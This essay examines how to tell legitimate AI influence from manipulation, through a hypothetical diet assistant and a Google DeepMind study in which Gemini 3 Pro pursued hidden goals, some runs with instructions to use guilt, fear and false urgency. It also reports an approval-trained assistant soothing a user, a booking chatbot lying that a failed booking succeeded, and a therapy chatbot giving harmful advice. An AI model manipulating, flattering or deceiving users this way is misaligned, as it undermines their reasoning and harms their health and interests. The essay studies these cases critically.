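A common proposal is to allow influence through reasons and evidence, but not influence that bypasses a person's reasoning. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, makes this distinction by separating *rational persuasion* from *manipulation*. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, and the person changes their mind only if these survive scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately gets around or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance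 by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. The study counts deception as a form of manipulation, but treats coercion and nudging as separate from it.

Under this rule, the assistant may tell Alice how much salt is in the burger and remind her why she asked it to refuse, but it may not tell her that the burger is healthy. It is less clear whether the assistant may soothe her. "One burger will hardly affect your health" is true on any given evening, but an assistant that repeats it every evening could lead her to eat hundreds of burgers. The harm comes from telling her only the facts that calm her, much as the seller in the two-option game led a buyer to the worse option by revealing one true value. To rule this out, the designer has to decide which facts Alice needs, and that depends on how much her health should matter compared with her enjoyment.

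Emotions cause a similar difficulty. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) imagines a digital health assistant that looks at a user's purchases and tells her, "You should be ashamed of yourself for ordering that meal." Shaming her seems to bypass her reasoning. But a fact about her blood pressure may frighten her because it matters, so a rule against all emotional messages would stop the assistant from warning her.

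Klenk also discusses the idea that manipulation lies on a scale between rational persuasion and coercion. In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle pointed out a problem with this idea. Someone who dresses up for a job interview neither argues nor coerces, yet hardly seems to be manipulating anyone.

It is also unclear how the rule applies to the order. A refusal gives Alice no reasons and removes an option, which would usually look like coercion, but she asked for the refusal. Whether it respects her reasoning depends on which of her two requests we think reflects that reasoning.

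### Influence in the open

Perhaps the soothing is wrong because Alice doesn't know about it. According to Klenk, the most influential idea about manipulation is that it is always hidden, so that the target isn't aware of it or couldn't easily become aware. He asks what has to be hidden. It could be the intended result, the psychological mechanism, or how someone produced the message. If it is the last, all unlabeled AI-written text would count as manipulation.

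An open assistant could tell Alice that she seems happier when it plays down the health risks, and ask whether it should continue. The Alice who made the first request would probably object, so openness would give her some protection. But whether influence is hidden isn't a reliable sign of whether it is manipulative. The shaming message hides neither its purpose nor its method, and it still seems manipulative. If Alice asks for help with her diet and the assistant lists salads first without mentioning it, the method is hidden, but she may not object.

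Klenk prefers an *indifference criterion*. Roughly, an influence is manipulative if whoever exerts it doesn't care whether it helps the other person see the reasons for what they do. The criterion fits Alice's case well. Training favoured the calming messages because they satisfied her, whether or not they helped her judge the risk. The criterion would apply even if every message were true and Alice knew about the practice. Nearly every chatbot trained on approval would also be manipulative by this criterion, including one whose advice happened to be sound.

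Openness may also protect people less than hoped. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), chatbots made people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, and the change was still there 14 days later. The researchers think users might not be aware of such influence, but they also cite an earlier study in which biased writing assistants shifted people's attitudes on social issues despite warnings about the bias.

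Labels could even backfire. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, points to evidence that telling people they are talking to an AI can deepen their trust in it. But that label doesn't reveal what the chatbot is trying to achieve, so the evidence isn't an argument against disclosing its aim. The study of writing assistants is more worrying because its warning was about the bias itself.

### Wishes about wishes

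People have wishes about their own wishes. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting them. The extension that Carroll and colleagues suggest for their model, in which people also evaluate changes in their own state of mind, would take such wishes into account. Suppose Alice stops worrying about her diet, and she rates the two ways this might happen as follows:

| How Alice stops worrying | Alice before the change | Alice after the change |
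|---|---|---|
| The assistant soothes her | −20 | 10 |
| New medical evidence reassures her | 0 | 10 |

Both versions of Alice accept being reassured by evidence, but only the later one accepts being soothed. The extension is useful because it records this difference. If there is no reassuring evidence, however, the agent can only soothe Alice or leave her worried, and her two versions disagree again.

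Alice's first request expressed a wish about her future wishes, which seems to support refusing the order. But her second request, to disregard the first, was also about which of her wishes should count. An assistant that follows her earliest such request will refuse the order, and one that follows her latest will place it.

The assistant needs to know why Alice made the first request before siding with it, even if it sounds wiser. Krook mentions a therapy chatbot that gave weight-loss advice to a user with an eating disorder. If Alice's wish to avoid "unhealthy" food came from such an illness, an assistant that enforced it could do serious harm.

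A designer could ask Alice, when she makes the first request, how she wants to be able to cancel it. She might choose a one-day wait, so that a lasting change of mind could cancel the request but a craving couldn't. This is a good practical solution if she thinks of it in advance, but otherwise the designer has to choose the length of the wait. The longer it is, the more power the Alice who made the first request has over the Alice who is hungry now.

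### Endorsement on reflection

Alice might be able to settle the conflict herself if she had time to think. *Constructive Alignment* proposes that people should endorse, on reflection, the way their preferences develop with an AI system. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines real conversations with language models, uses a similar test to decide whether a chatbot has distorted someone's values. It counts a change of position as genuine moral learning if the user reflects on the chatbot's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values. Regretting an action only because it turned out badly, as Alice would if the burger upset her stomach, is not enough to show distortion.

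The soothing could pass this test. Alice is truly satisfied at the end of the story, and she might well feel that her relaxed attitude is her own. Someone reading the conversations could object that she never thought the matter through, but the verdict would then depend on the reader's idea of careful thought rather than on what Alice feels.

The result also depends on when and how someone asks Alice. *Constructive Alignment* reviews evidence that hunger affects how impatient people are, and that people often value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had no strong preference before. People can also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. Alice might reject her strict diet before dinner and endorse it afterwards. If the assistant asks her just after she orders the burger, ordering it may already have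 made her want it more.

One could instead imagine what Alice would want if she knew all the relevant facts and could think clearly for as long as she liked. Carroll and colleagues' list of objectives would class this as a privileged evaluation. They point out that people may never reach the state of mind they aspire to, and their model leaves out such unreachable states. The assistant would have to guess what an ideally thoughtful Alice would say. Alice can't correct the guess, because she can only answer as her ordinary self, so the guess could easily reflect the designer's own opinion about burgers.

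### Legitimate changes of mind

Nora Ammann looks at how a change of values comes about, without asking whether the new values are better. The core claim of her essay series, *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, is that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In one of her examples, a man suspects jazz has some value he doesn't yet hear, so he listens to it for weeks and comes to love it. In another, a woman comes to love jazz because a cult uses psychological techniques and drugs on her. Both end up with the same taste, so the objection to the second case must be to how she acquired it.

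Ammann suggests that the difference depends on how much each person determined the process, and whether they could slow it down, stop it or redirect it. The soothing does badly by this standard, since Alice neither started it nor had a real chance to stop it. But refusing her requests forever could be wrong too. Suppose she has recovered from her illness and now cares more about eating out with friends. An assistant that kept refusing would obstruct a change she had made for herself.

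Alice's original request is a difficult case for this account because she freely chose an arrangement meant to stop her from changing course. The assistant should refuse the order if it matters most that she determined the process, but place it if it matters most that she can still change course.

Ammann also describes someone who becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommender system shows them many jazz videos, and finds it unclear whether this is legitimate. She presents self-determination as a starting point and wants to test it on parenting and education. These are hard tests, because a small child has little control over its upbringing, yet few people would say that this makes every value it learns illegitimate. She also accepts that her criterion would forbid some changes for the better, such as making everyone peaceful by pressing a button.

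### Keeping options open

An assistant could also try to preserve or widen what a person is able to do, without working out what they want or should want. Du and colleagues proposed this kind of assistance in 2020, and Myers and colleagues developed it in 2024. It relies on a quantity called *empowerment*, which measures how much a person's actions can affect what happens:

empowerment = the largest possible value of I(a; s′).

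Here a is the person's action and s′ is the situation it leads to. I(a; s′), the mutual information, measures how much we learn about the resulting situation from knowing the action. The largest possible value is taken over all the ways in which the person might choose among their actions. If each action has a certain result, empowerment in bits is

log₂(number of different situations the person can bring about).

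Suppose Alice can order a salad, a soup, a burger or a pizza. Her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the assistant refuses to order either the burger or the pizza, her empowerment falls to log₂ 2 = 1 bit, so the assistant should place the order. Rewarding empowerment also gives the assistant no reason to soothe her, because her empowerment is the same whether she enjoys burgers or hates them. This is an advantage over rewarding her satisfaction.

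The answer can depend on how far ahead empowerment is measured. If years of fast food would leave Alice too ill to travel or play sports, refusing tonight's burger might preserve more options than it removes. The ability to make a binding promise to oneself is also an option. If the assistant always obeys her latest request, she can do nothing today to affect what it will order next month, but if it enforces her promise, she has fewer choices then. The designer therefore still has to choose between the earlier and the later Alice when deciding over what period to measure empowerment.

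The designer also decides which situations count as different. If the menu has one salad and 15 kinds of burger, refusing all the burgers reduces Alice's empowerment from 4 bits to 0. If the designer only distinguishes healthy from unhealthy meals, the same refusal reduces it from 1 bit to 0. Most people would care far more about losing the only salad than about losing one of 15 burgers, but the formula treats all distinct results alike. To correct this, a designer would have to give some options more weight, which requires a view about which options are worth having.

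### Asking instead of steering

The assistant could also answer Alice's request with a question. In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) warns that people facing increasingly complex decisions may become ineffective without AI, but may no longer govern themselves if AI steers their choices. He proposes systems that ask useful questions and support open-ended inquiry, as Socrates did, instead of guiding people towards a conclusion chosen in advance.

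Sunstein argues that nudges are inevitable because every choice has to be presented in some way. Koralus replies that many choices can be worded in lots of equivalent ways with roughly the same average result. He also distinguishes an arrangement that nobody planned from one designed to steer people, comparing them to an old city that grew gradually and a planned one. A canteen has to put some dish first, but a manager who chooses the order for its effect is doing something different from one who doesn't.

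Koralus fears that large-scale nudging by AI would shape how whole populations think and stop people from learning independently of each other. If assistants steered millions of people towards the same diet, fewer of them would try anything else, and a mistake in the advice could take longer to discover. He also mentions a 2022 reanalysis that found no evidence for the effects of nudges after correcting for publication bias. If nudges do so little, they are less of a threat to autonomy, so his warning depends on AI systems steering people much more effectively than the interventions in that reanalysis did.

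The assistant might say to Alice, "In March you asked me to refuse this. What has changed?" This lets her explain that she has recovered, or realise that she is only tired. The assistant needs to know much less about her than it would to predict her considered judgement. But the question isn't neutral, because she has to justify changing her mind. Asking "What would you enjoy tonight?" would probably lead to more burgers. If she says nothing has changed and she just wants some fries, the assistant still has to order them or refuse. Being questioned about every order would also soon become tiresome, and this is the burden Koralus hopes AI will reduce.

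### Measuring attempts and effects

Manipulation is easier to define than to detect. Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure it in nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. They separated harm in the *process*, which occurs whenever an AI tries to get around someone's reasoning, from harm in the *outcome*, which occurs if the person ends up believing or doing something that is bad for them.

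Participants considered a public policy, divided money between two investment funds, or chose between two food supplements. The funds and supplements were invented. In the health task, for instance, one supplement worked better but had a higher risk of side effects. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 before and after one of three experiences:

- reading cards with one-sided information;
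- talking to the language model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of favouring one side but had been told not to invent facts or deceive;
- talking to the same model with instructions to use specific manipulative techniques for its hidden goal.

They could then act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment for a trial of the supplement. The researchers compared the AI conversations with the cards by using

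odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)],

where p₁ is the share of people who changed after talking to the AI and p₀ the share who changed after reading the cards. If 40% changed sides after a conversation and 25% after reading the cards, the odds ratio would be 2.

To count attempts at manipulation, the researchers had another language model search the conversations about public policy for eight techniques: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other people, making someone doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one appeared in 30.3% of the tested model's replies when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had a hidden goal but no such instructions.

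The effects on people's opinions did not follow the same pattern:

| Topic | Becoming more certain of the favoured side | Switching to the favoured side |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both AI versions beat the cards, with no significant difference between them | Same result |
| Finance | Instructed manipulation did best, then the hidden goal alone, then the cards | Both AI versions beat the cards, with no significant difference between them |
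| Health | The hidden goal alone did worse than the cards | Instructed manipulation did best |

On public policy, the model instructed to manipulate produced more than three times as many manipulative replies, but did not change significantly more minds. The health results suggest that the instructions can sometimes make a difference, though the researchers did not count manipulative replies on that topic. Effects also varied by country, differing significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and either Britain or the United States.

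Some techniques may have been counterproductive. People were less likely to move towards the model's side when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it maligned others or made them doubt their own surroundings. These are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting.

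Counting attempts therefore can't replace measuring effects. But some people may have changed their minds because of good arguments rather than manipulation, which is why the researchers call the measure "persuasive efficacy". Both AI versions also had a hidden goal, and without a model that openly argued for one side, the results can't show whether hiding the goal made any difference. Because the funds and supplements were invented, participants who switched from one product to another were not clearly worse off.

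In Alice's case, the shaming message would count as a manipulation attempt even if she laughed at it. The soothing would probably not count unless the assistant made a false promise, because none of the eight techniques covers calming someone down. The soothing could still fit the researchers' definition of manipulation, so a model might do well on this test while doing what Carroll and colleagues worry about.

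### Where the rules draw the line

Google used some of these results in the documentation for Gemini 3 Pro, and Akbulut and colleagues note that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI also refer to manipulation or related ideas in public documents. Lawmakers have used a different standard. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities, but only when they cause or are likely to cause "significant harm".

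A failed attempt to shame Alice would therefore count in Google DeepMind's test but almost certainly not under Article 5. Years of soothing that damaged her heart probably wouldn't count in the test, but might fall under Article 5 if the assistant had exploited a vulnerability.

Each approach suits its purpose. A developer testing a model before release can observe what it does but not what will happen to its users years later, and can't ethically cause participants serious harm to find out. Akbulut and colleagues also point out that small harms to individuals may add up across a society. But lawmakers have reason to require more than a single clumsy appeal to guilt before they ban a product.

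Krook doubts that the Act will prevent the kind of harm Alice faces. He accepts that it covers significant harm that builds up over time. But a chatbot can worsen someone's state of mind over months through conversations that each seem insignificant, and the person may become attached to it even while knowing it is an AI. If Alice became ill after a thousand friendly chats, it would be hard to show which ones had caused it, or that she would have eaten differently without them.

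### Is judging the means neutral?

People who write rules about the means of influence also disagree about which means are acceptable. Akbulut and colleagues treat giving someone sound reasons as the model of respectful influence. But *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, deducts 3 points from a reply that uses subtle tactics to steer users away from a value they have stated. Its examples include counterarguments the user didn't ask for.

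Suppose Alice says that enjoying her food now matters more to her than living longer. If the assistant honestly reminds her why she used to think otherwise, one standard counts this as rational persuasion and the other as manipulating her values. If she also says, wrongly, that salt has no effect on blood pressure, *HumanAgencyBench* deducts 7 points from a reply that ignores the error. To score well, an assistant should therefore correct Alice's facts and leave her values alone. This is a reasonable view of what respect requires, but many doctors and friends would reject it because they think caring about someone sometimes means arguing with them about what matters.

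Klenk stresses that the choice of definition has practical consequences. He compares definitions to searchlights, which bring some cases into view and leave others in the dark. A broad definition of manipulation can cover too much and burden designers with requirements that have little to do with people's original worries, even if it seems safer. Someone who mainly fears pushy chatbots will tend to prefer a broad definition, while someone who mainly fears that an assistant will say nothing as Alice ruins her health may want a narrower one.

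Judging the means of influence still requires less agreement than ranking its outcomes. Hardly anyone would dispute that the booking chatbot wronged its users by claiming a failed booking had gone through, whether or not the trip was a good idea. People who disagree about travel, food and much else can support a ban on such lies. But the assistant could still choose among many true things to tell Alice, some of which would make her more likely to order the burger and others less likely. An agent trained by reward will learn to choose the ones that increase its reward, so the designer still has to decide whether to reward it for her health, her satisfaction or her keeping to her first request.
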